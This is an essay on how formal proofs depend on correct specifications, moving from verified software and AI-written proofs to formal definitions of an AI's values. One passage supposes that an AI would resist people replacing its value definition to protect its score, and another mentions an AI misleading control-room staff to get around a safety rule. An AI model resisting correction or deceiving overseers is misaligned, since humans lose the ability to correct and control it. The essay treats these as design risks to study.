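Formal verification means proving that a program meets a specification, under stated assumptions, in enough detail for a computer to check every step. The specification is a mathematical statement of what the program should do. The assumptions are what the proof takes for granted, such as that the processor works. A proof checker accepts a proof only if each step follows from earlier ones, so it doesn't matter who or what wrote it. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers writing these proofs one of the best uses for language models, because the checker will reject any invalid proof they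 produce.

### A sorting program that loses everything

Suppose a specification for a sorting program requires only that no item in the output be larger than the next one. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list is useless for sorting, but it provably meets this specification for every input, because an empty list has no neighbouring items to be in the wrong order.

Adding requirements one at a time shows how much the first version left out. For each version, the table gives an output that it still allows when the input is 3, 1, 1.

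| Requirement added | Output still allowed |
|---|---|
| The output is in order | An empty list |
| It is as long as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| Every item in it occurs in the input | 1, 1, 1 |
| Every item in the input occurs in it | 1, 3, 3 |
| Each item occurs as often as in the input | Only 1, 1, 3 |

The last version is what people mean by sorting, but it sets no time limit, so a program that tries every possible ordering meets it. At a billion orderings a second, that program could take about 490 million years to sort 25 items.

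Gaps in a specification matter more when a search produces the program than when a person writes it. A programmer who wants to sort a list is unlikely to return an empty one by accident, because the programmer knows what sorting is for. A search for the shortest program that meets the first specification would almost immediately find one that returns an empty list.

### What engineers found in verified systems

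seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and keeps programs apart. It has 8,700 lines of C code, according to the project's article *seL4*. The proof shows that this code does only what the specification allows. Klein and colleagues (2009) assumed that the compiler, assembly code, boot code, cache management and hardware were correct, and wrote that "we prove everything else".

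On some processors, the proof no longer assumes that the compiler is correct, because an automatic tool now checks the compiled program against the C code. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the remaining assumptions, including the correctness of about 340 lines of assembly code and 1,200 lines of boot code. The proof also assumes that no device misuses its ability to write directly to memory. A faulty network card with direct memory access could overwrite the kernel even if every step of the proof is correct.

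A separate proof shows that seL4 does not leak secrets between programs, but it assumes the hardware model includes every channel through which information could leak. This assumption is known to be false. For instance, the proof does not cover timing channels, in which one program learns a secret from how long an operation takes.

CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the original program allows. The proof is eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025). In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr (2011) ran randomly generated C programs through CompCert and ordinary compilers and compared the results. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs in various compilers.

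Yang and colleagues found errors in CompCert only outside the verified part. Some were in the code that prepared a C program for the verified stages. Another was in the formal model of the PowerPC processor. CompCert had produced an instruction containing the number −44,432, but the processor has only 16 bits for that number, so it can't be lower than −32,768. The model had no such limit, so the instruction was correct according to the proof. They then tested a newer version for about six years of processor time and found no wrong code.

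Fonseca, Zhang, Wang and Krishnamurthy (2017) studied three verified distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate over a network. They found 16 bugs, of which 11 were in the unverified code connecting the verified part to resources such as the network and disk, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. One specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once, so a version that made a payment twice after one request could still have passed verification.

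These results are good evidence that verification works, since the proved code held up much better than the code around it. They also show where to look for the remaining errors. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) proposes replacing the label "formally verified" with one that names the property, as in "verified property X of Y".

### Proofs written by AI

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The project took existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many odd inputs and watch for crashes, and turned each into a specification that the compiled test program will exit normally on every input under 64 megabytes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test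 Entry Points* (2026) reports that the main conditions are that each program runs as a single thread, with a fixed amount of memory, on a model of Linux and a RISC-V processor.

The proofs total about 180 million lines, and writing them uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. But not crashing is a weak requirement. A decompression library that always returned an empty file would meet it, unless the fuzz test also checked the contents.

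The project used stronger specifications elsewhere. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's decompression code agrees with the published standard for the file format. Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that it followed a formal account of how CPython, the standard interpreter, behaves. To compare the new interpreter with CPython itself, the project ran over 1.7 million random programs on both. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, and the roughly 850 disagreements were all known edge cases. A proof could not have replaced this test, because it would have relied on the same formal account.

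Less careful uses of AI can produce proofs that establish almost nothing. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle et al., 2026) reproduced an earlier method in which a language model writes code for a verifier called Dafny. On one set of programming problems, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the samples, but 94.7% of those contained no requirement about the result, and the prompt had not asked for one. The paper's own system forces the model to link each program to a specification, yet 11% to 15% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests.

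In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) give the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. The specification requires only an answer of at least zero, so a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes. They conclude that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications and models.

### The wrong theorem, correctly proved

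Mathematicians had a similar experience with problem 124 on a website that collects Paul Erdős's questions. In November 2025, Aristotle, an AI from the company Harmonic, solved it within hours and wrote a proof that Lean, a proof checker, accepted.

One case of the problem is whether every sufficiently large number can be made by adding powers of 3, 4 and 7. The powers come from three lists (1, 3, 9, 27 and so on; 1, 4, 16 and so on; and 1, 7, 49 and so on), and each entry can be used at most once. The general problem allows any set of numbers d of 3 or more for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. For 3, 4 and 7, the fractions are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which add up to exactly 1.

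In order, the entries are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16 and so on. Sums of the three 1s give every number up to 3. Adding the 3 extends the range to 6, and adding the 4 extends it to 10. A gap could appear only if an entry exceeded the sum of the entries before it by more than 1, and none does.

The version in a 1996 paper by Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li leaves out the 1s, and possibly further small powers. Without the 1s, we cannot make 5, 6, 8 or 15 from the same three lists. The question is then whether every large enough number can be made, and the easy argument no longer works.

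Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, asked other Lean users whether an AI's solution to Erdős problem 124 was a big deal. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone who knew the problem should first check that the formal statement was correct. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős Problems website, explained that the AI had proved the easier version of the problem and apparently nothing about the harder one. But Erdős had himself published the easier version, in two obscure collections in 1997. Bloom speculated that Erdős might have meant the harder version and written it down wrongly.

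If so, the formal statement accurately reproduced a text that misstated what was intended. Lean could not detect this error, and people found it by comparing a short statement with an older paper. The research organisation Epoch AI now includes such a check in a benchmark of open problems, for which Bloom reviewed every machine-written statement.

### What a program proof can establish

*The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (Gavran, 2026) attributes the new interest in verification mainly to AI coding. The objections to verification date from a time when people wrote such proofs by hand. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued that mathematicians believe a theorem because many of them have read the proof, retold it and used the result. They argued that nobody would do this for the long, dull proof that a program works, so such a proof deserves little trust.

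Proof checkers answer most of this objection, since they can check a proof however dull it is. De Millo and colleagues also pointed out that requirements start out informal. Somebody has to turn them into a formal specification, and that step can't be a formal proof. Their account of trust still seems right for this step. The forum discussion of problem 124 was the kind of social process they described, applied to the statement instead of the proof.

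Fetzer (1988) argued that a proof concerns an abstract program, while users rely on a physical machine, whose behaviour we can establish only by observing it. His article provoked furious letters from computer scientists, but seL4's list of assumptions largely concedes his point and mentions that a cosmic ray could change the computer's memory.

MetaEthical.AI has both gaps. Ku had to turn informal ideas about rationality into code, and the code's conclusions apply to real people only if its models of their brains are accurate.

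### Finding mistakes in a definition of values

Engineers find specification errors mostly by using the system and by comparing the specification with an independent one, and then they repair the errors they find. All three steps become harder when the specification defines what an AI should value.

Anyone who uses the faulty sorting program will notice that items are missing. Errors in a definition of values are harder to recognize, because the definition is supposed to go beyond people's present opinions, so a surprising answer might be an error or a discovery. If the output of Ku's program implied that people should stop eating meat, critics' disagreement alone would not prove it wrong. If the output implied that everyone should be tortured, nearly all of us would rightly conclude that the program was faulty. People can therefore find gross errors by using the program, if they see the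 answer before an AI acts on it. But they would see only an estimate, because nobody can run the full definition.

People could still write independent specifications of values and compare them. If Ku's definition and Christiano's gave opposite answers about a simple case, at least one would be wrong. Agreement would be weaker evidence that both were right, because people who work separately can make the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 programmers write the same program separately and ran a million tests on each version. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Philosophers who have read the same books may also share mistakes. There is also no existing system whose behaviour settles most disagreements about values, as CPython's does for Python.

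People can repair a definition on paper as often as they like. Nobody had to run Ku's program for a reader to show Ku that it failed to rank gambles. Once a capable AI has adopted the definition as its goal, repair may be much harder. Suppose the AI expects to score 100 by its current definition if nobody interferes, but only 60 by that same definition if people replace it with a better one. The AI then has a reason to give up as much as 40 points to stop them.

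Indirect definitions partly address specification error. An AI that follows QACI would use evidence that it had misjudged the user's answer, since that answer determines its goal. It would not accept that QACI was the wrong definition just because people told it so. But the user could answer with a formula that rewards the AI for accepting corrections. This works only if the rest of the definition is good enough for the AI to find that answer.

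Engineers can also check a specification by trying to prove consequences that any good specification should have. The first sorting specification fails such a check because it does not imply that the output is as long as the input. This method carries over almost unchanged to a specification of values. For example, someone could try to prove that if every brain's rational utility function ranks one outcome above another, then Ku's combined ranking does too. Such a proof does not require an unlimited computer, but each check covers only a property that somebody thought of.

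### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposed applying this kind of proof to AI systems. In its framework, a world model describes how the AI's actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the AI's behaviour meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be probabilistic, such as a chance of harm below one in a million. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency had already announced Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme led by Dalrymple and based on similar ideas.

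Critics doubt that anyone can write the specification or the world model. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to models, and that models of people, bodies and societies are far too crude to support strong guarantees about harm. Even if a proof puts the risk below one in a million, a 1% chance that the specification or the model misses something important means the risk could still be as high as about 1%.

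Defenders reply that a safety specification need not contain everything people value. It can cover one task and rule out particular harms. An AI that balances an electricity grid might have to keep the frequency between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz. On its own, this requirement has the same flaw as the first sorting specification, since the AI could meet it by disconnecting every customer. But grid engineers would notice the flaw at once and add a requirement to keep supplying people. They can draw on decades of operating rules and test the controller on a simulated grid before using it.

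I find no such stopping point for a complete definition of values.

The reply works because a safety specification only has to rule out some outcomes, and making it too strict just reduces performance somewhat. But Ku's definition has to rank every outcome the AI could bring about, so an omission anywhere in it can change what the AI aims for.

The two kinds of specification could still work together. An AI with a flawed definition of values might try to disconnect a city, and a separate rule about supplying customers would block it. The rule helps only against harms that its designers foresaw and that the world model can represent. If the model contains only generators, power lines and customers, a proof based on it does not cover an AI that disconnects the city by misleading control room staff.

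## What would count as progress or refutation

Scientists and mathematicians have often replaced a vague concept with an exact one, and some of these replacements gained nearly universal acceptance. Those successes offer a standard for judging definitions of values that nobody can run.

### Carnap's criteria and Strawson's objection

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called such a replacement an explication and proposed four criteria for a good one. Pinder (2018), in *On Strawson’s Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, illustrates them with Carnap's own example, the replacement of "warmer", which depends on how things feel, with temperature:

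- Similarity: the exact concept can do most of the vague one's work. Things that feel warmer usually have a higher temperature.
- Exactness: explicit rules determine when the concept applies. For temperature, the rules refer to thermometers.
- Fruitfulness: the concept helps people to state laws or prove theorems. Temperature appears in the ideal gas law.
- Simplicity: the rules and laws are simple.

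The criteria can conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* gives the example of whales, which biologists stopped counting as fish because they found a narrower concept more useful. On Carnap's view, an explication can be better or worse for a purpose, but none is the single correct one.

Ku's definition does well on exactness. It has not yet proved fruitful, since nobody has reported a theorem about it. Nobody knows how closely its output would match what people mean by "good".

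P. F. Strawson objected that exact scientific concepts do not solve philosophical puzzles about everyday ones, and that offering them only serves "to change the subject". He compared it to giving a physiology textbook to someone who says with a sigh that he wishes he understood the human heart. Pinder thinks the objection is stronger than this comparison suggests. For Strawson, solving a puzzle means finding the mistake that led to it and explaining why the mistake was tempting. A thermometer reading of 34°C, for example, does not tell us whether a bath that feels warm to one person and cool to another is really either. Carnap replied that such puzzles often come from the vagueness of ordinary language, so a clearer question may rightly replace the old one.

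Astronomers could safely change the meaning of "planet" a little, because excluding Pluto from their exact definition did not affect Pluto itself. But an AI that pursued an exact replacement for "good" would act on every difference between the two concepts. Many philosophers think Carnap put fruitfulness above similarity to the original concept, but for an AI's goal, similarity should come first.

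Someone might answer that our concept of "good" is defective and we should want a different one. McPherson and Plunkett (2025), in *After Metaethics*, discuss a field that assesses our normative concepts and possible alternatives. But anyone who proposes a concept less similar to ours has to argue that it is better, and "better" is one of the words in dispute.

### How Turing's definition won acceptance

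In the 1930s logicians wanted an exact replacement for the idea of a method that a person could follow with pencil and paper and no insight. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), Alonzo Church proposed that the functions people can calculate this way are those definable by repeated substitution of a certain kind. Kurt Gödel found the proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory". Church and Stephen Kleene proved that a very different definition gives the same functions, but Gödel seems to have changed his mind only when he saw Alan Turing's version.

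Turing started from the observation that a person doing calculations can distinguish only finitely many symbols, look at a few at a time, and follow a finite list of rules. He described a machine with just these abilities, argued that it could do whatever the person could do, and proved his definition equivalent to Church's. Gödel called the analysis correct "beyond any doubt".

Emil Post thought Church had presented a hypothesis as a definition, which "blinds us to the need of its continual verification". The same complaint applies to definitions of values. Ku can define "rational utility function" however Ku likes, but the claim that an AI should pursue that function is a hypothesis.

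Turing's definition was also fruitful. In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann wrote that they expected logicians to find a mechanical method for deciding whether any given formula in a basic system of logic is provable. Church and Turing proved in 1936 that there is no such method, which nobody could have done without an exact account of what a method is. The 1938 edition of Hilbert and Ackermann's book left out the sentence stating their expectation.

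### Trapping a concept between two definitions

In his 1967 paper "Informal rigour and completeness proofs", Georg Kreisel presented a way to argue that an informal concept coincides with a formal one. *On the methodology of informal rigour* (2021) examines that paper, and Smith's *Squeezing arguments* (2010) sets out the argument as it applies to logical validity.

An argument is valid if no reinterpretation of its non-logical words makes the premises true and the conclusion false. For example, "All cats are mammals, Tom is a mammal, so Tom is a cat" is invalid. If "cats" means multiples of 4, "mammals" means even numbers and "Tom" means 6, the premises are true and the conclusion is false. The concept of validity is still vague, because it leaves open which reinterpretations count, including some involving enormous infinite collections. Kreisel's argument has three steps:

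1. If a standard system of logic contains a proof of the argument, the argument is valid, because every rule in the system preserves truth.
2. If the argument is valid, it has no counterexample about whole numbers, because any such counterexample would be one of the reinterpretations.
3. If the argument has no counterexample about whole numbers, the system contains a proof of it. This is a theorem.

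Validity lies between two exact concepts that cover the same arguments, so it must cover those arguments too. The same reasoning fails for "tall". Everyone over seven feet is tall and every tall person is over five feet, but many people are between those heights, so the bounds don't determine exactly who is tall.

Chow (2016), in *Counterfactuals in relative computability theory*, objects that such an argument is only partly mathematical, because someone still has to accept the steps connecting the informal concept to the exact ones. Smith adds that the squeeze works only after some informal tidying. Before that, people have no settled view on whether "The cup contains water, so it contains H2O" is valid. In *Squeezing Church's Thesis Again* (2010), Smith defends a similar proof for Turing's definition, but admits that few others believe such a proof exists.

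A squeeze for values might go as follows. Suppose we replace "A is better than B for her" with the more precise "A is better than B by her own standards". A is better by her standards if she would prefer it at the end of every acceptable course of reflection, and only if she would prefer it at the end of at least one. To close the gap between these two conditions, somebody would have to prove that all acceptable courses of reflection end in the same preference.

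A squeezing argument about values requires that all acceptable ways of reflecting lead to the same answer. This is false for a person who becomes a vegetarian only if they hear the arguments in a certain order, unless one of the orders is unacceptable. The argument could still succeed on questions where everyone's reflection converges, such as whether to stop a pointless pain. A moral realist, who thinks that moral facts do not depend on anyone's attitudes, would reject even a precise concept of value based on reflection. Nobody appears to have attempted a squeezing argument for values, and nobody has a description of reflection as uncontroversial as Turing's description of a clerk computing by hand.

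### Six possible findings

| Finding | What it would show | Has it happened? |
|---|---|---|
| An internal contradiction | Nothing satisfies the definition as written | Nobody has reported one. Ku's missing ranking of gambles was an omission |
| A monstrous answer in a clear case | The definition is unfaithful, unless our moral judgement is wrong | Not in a full run, which is impossible, but people can construct such cases on paper |
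| An arbitrary choice reverses the result | The choice is really part of the definition and needs a defence | Yes, for AIXI's reference machine and for the list of outcomes in Ku's compromise |
| Independent definitions agree | The answer probably doesn't depend on one author's assumptions | No. Nobody appears to have applied two of them to the same case |
| A definition replaces a primitive | The specification needs less judgement from outside | Partly. Ku defines "belief", and Kosoy defines which computations a universe runs |
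| An unexpected theorem | The definition is fruitful | Yes, for AIXI, but not for Ku's definition |

A contradiction can be useful. In 1945 Carl Hempel showed that two plausible assumptions about evidence imply that every statement confirms every other. The first is that observing something a theory implies is evidence for the theory. The second is that evidence for a theory is also evidence for whatever the theory implies. "Grass is green and the Moon is made of cheese" implies that grass is green, so green grass is evidence for the whole statement. The statement also implies that the Moon is made of cheese, so green grass is evidence for that too.

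Carnap traced the trouble to two meanings of "confirms". The first assumption holds only if "confirms" means "makes probable", and the second only if it means "makes more probable than before". A contradiction in a definition of values might similarly show that "what she values" is being used to mean both what she would choose and what she would approve of choosing.

Reversals are the most damaging finding so far. In *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, Ku replied to the reversal about outcomes by taking the list of outcomes as given, which leaves the choice to whoever supplies the list. Justifying one list, or proving that all reasonable lists give the same result, would repair the definition.

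Agreement between definitions is stronger evidence for them when they start from very different ideas. Church based his definition of computability on a rule of substitution, while Turing based his on a clerk doing calculations. Ku's, Oesterheld's and Kosoy's definitions could all take the same simple simulated agent as input, so researchers could compare their outputs.

Replacing a primitive is progress only if the new definition does not implicitly rely on the same primitive. Rescorla (2016), in *Church’s Thesis and the Conceptual Analysis of Computability*, finds this problem even in accounts of computability based on Turing's work. Turing's machines manipulate symbols, so we need a notation to connect the symbols with numbers. Suppose the notation for a program's number ends in 1 if the program eventually halts and in 0 otherwise. A machine that copies the last digit would then solve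 the halting problem. To exclude this notation, we have to require that notations be computable, but computability is the concept we were trying to define.

Rescorla still accepts that Turing's definition picks out the right functions. A definition of values could also give the right answers without explaining what values are, and that would be enough for an AI. But people checked Turing's definition against many functions they already knew how to calculate, and there is no comparable set of settled answers about what people would value after reflection.

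### Blaming the definition or the judgement

If a program implies that torturing innocent people is good, either the program or our moral judgement is wrong. How much the result counts against the program depends on how sure we were of each.

Suppose a sceptic is 30% confident in a definition and thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that such torture is good. An enthusiast is 90% confident in the definition and, after reading some clever arguments, thinks there is a 20% chance that the torture is good. Both think a faulty definition would have a 10% chance of endorsing it. If the definition does endorse the torture, then by Bayes' theorem the sceptic's confidence falls to about 0.4%. The enthusiast's rises to about 95%, because the enthusiast thinks a correct definition was twice as likely as a faulty one to endorse it.

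People could at least write down their clear cases, and how sure they are of each, before anyone sees the output. This would stop them from deciding afterwards that an awkward case was never clear, though it would not make the enthusiast and the sceptic agree.

We can find a monstrous case without running a program. Hambly and Yeo discuss one that Neil Sinhababu devised against a theory on which "right" refers to whatever makes the best overall sense of a community's use of the word. If anti-egalitarian influences shaped that use for long enough, then on that theory "right" could come to refer to entrenching the advantages of the rich.

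A version of this case applies to Ku's definition, because its penalty for distortion would not remove bad higher-order standards that a brain had before the simulation began. If most people had acquired such standards, the program could treat the resulting preferences as rational. Ku does not believe in norms that apply to all agents, and so might have to accept the result or add a new condition.

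### What a theory of moral words can justify

Some philosophers hope to work out what is right from a theory of what "right" refers to. The theory gives conditions for being the referent, and they investigate and find that some property, such as satisfying the most desires, meets them. It follows that acts are right exactly when they have that property. Hambly and Yeo accept that the argument is valid but give three reasons why it cannot by itself justify its conclusion.

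First, people are committed to considering whether a property is morally important, for example by thinking about particular cases, before they treat it as important. A theory of what they mean should be consistent with that commitment, but they would have to ignore it to accept the argument.

Second, it can be circular, as when someone accepts a theory partly because it implies that torture is wrong and then cites the theory as evidence that torture is wrong.

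Third, it takes a detour through a theory of "right". The judgements that support the theory also support the moral conclusion directly, whether or not the theory is true. Similarly, seeing a ball go between the posts is evidence that a football match is under way, even if the referee disallows the goal.

Hambly and Yeo allow that a theory may avoid the first two problems if it defines "right" as what people would think after debate and critical reflection, since that reflection can include the missing check. Ku's definition may qualify, because its simulated brains revise their values by their own standards. But our grounds for believing a surprising answer would then be the reasoning that led to it, so Ku's wish for an AI that shows its work is more than an extra precaution.

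Ku proposes checking the theory against our concept of "ought". The program would find the concept in people's brains, work out what it picks out in many possible situations, and compare that with what the theory recommends. The theory could fail this check because its account of meaning is separate from its account of rational values. Failure would be serious because it would be by the theory's own standards, while a pass would be weaker evidence because the two sides of the comparison are not independent.

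Ku suggests extending the check to cases where we ought to revise our concept to match the theory, which makes the check easier to pass. If every mismatch could count as a reason to change the concept, the check would test nothing, so Ku would need to specify in advance which mismatches count against the theory. Nobody has run the check, which requires models of real brains.

### Dai's warning

In *Please, Don’t Roll Your Own Metaethics*, Wei Dai recalls interning in a company's cryptography department. A colleague elsewhere in the company had invented a random number generator and wanted to use it in a product. Dai had no experience breaking such systems but soon found a way to predict its output, and the inventor gave up. Cryptographers learn from such episodes how easily people trust their own designs, and they tell one another not to "roll your own crypto".

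Dai thinks philosophers are at least as prone to overconfidence but rarely have such a clean way to refute one another. They can usually show only that an idea has strange implications, which its supporters can accept, as the enthusiast does. Philosophy also has no standard library of tested theories to use instead.

A commenter on *Please, Don’t Roll Your Own Metaethics* suspected that people accept repugnant conclusions partly to show how rational they are. Another had just as often seen people trust untested intuitions too much. If both are right, neither accepting a shocking output nor rejecting it is a sign of good judgement.

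The warning applies to deploying a theory, or building something important that depends on it. Dai does not object to inventing theories, so Ku's published prototype is acceptable by this standard, and an AI that ran on it would not be. Dai suggests four alternatives:

1. Design safety schemes that do not depend on disputed philosophy, and explain why the outcome would be acceptable under each plausible position.
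2. Try to solve metaphilosophy, the question of how philosophical reasoning works, in a way that everyone can accept after long review.
3. If these look too hard, tell company leaders, officials and the public, and don't let them accept a scheme with hidden philosophical assumptions.
4. Support a pause in AI development.

One commenter asked why inventing your own metaphilosophy would be any safer. Dai answered that people have worked much more on metaethics, so it is less likely to have an easy breakthrough left, but did not rate the chances in metaphilosophy highly either.

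The first alternative provides a test that someone could carry out now. If moral realism is true, Ku's program works well only if people's own standards would lead them to the moral facts. Otherwise, an AI could serve people's considered values perfectly and still act wrongly. Christiano's 2012 definition depends less on a particular theory, because the simulated person can change their mind about metaethics, but it also fails if that person never finds the moral facts. Nobody has published this kind of analysis of either definition for every plausible metaethical position.

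### Newton or phlogiston

In the discussion of *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, Ku imagined that others might eventually replace every component of the theory while keeping some of its flavour, and hoped this would be "more like replacing Newtonian mechanics than phlogiston".

Einstein's theory replaced Newton's but kept most of its results as approximations. At the Earth's orbital speed of 30 kilometres a second, the two theories' values for an object's momentum differ by about five parts in a billion. Chemists once thought that burning things released a substance called phlogiston. They later found that burning things combine with oxygen, which is why some metals gain weight when they burn. No quantity in modern chemistry corresponds even approximately to an amount of phlogiston.

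Somebody could test which case Ku's theory resembles by replacing one component and comparing the answers. A new measure of charity might change the program's answer about the smoker but not about a man with a burnt hand who wants the pain to stop. Ku's theory would then resemble Newton's, especially if the new measure also explained why the old one worked in easy cases. If the easy answers changed too, the old component was probably not measuring anything.

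Some failures would damage Ku's theory more than others. Most of it would survive a change from ranking outcomes to ranking gambles. The thermostat objection is more serious, because if what people want depends on their surroundings, searching only the brain won't find it. Ku might still rescue the approach by modelling each brain together with its usual environment.

So far the comparison favours neither side. Newton's theory had two centuries of successful predictions for Einstein's theory to preserve. Ku's theory has no such record, but it could start one with correct answers about simulated agents whose values the experimenters know.
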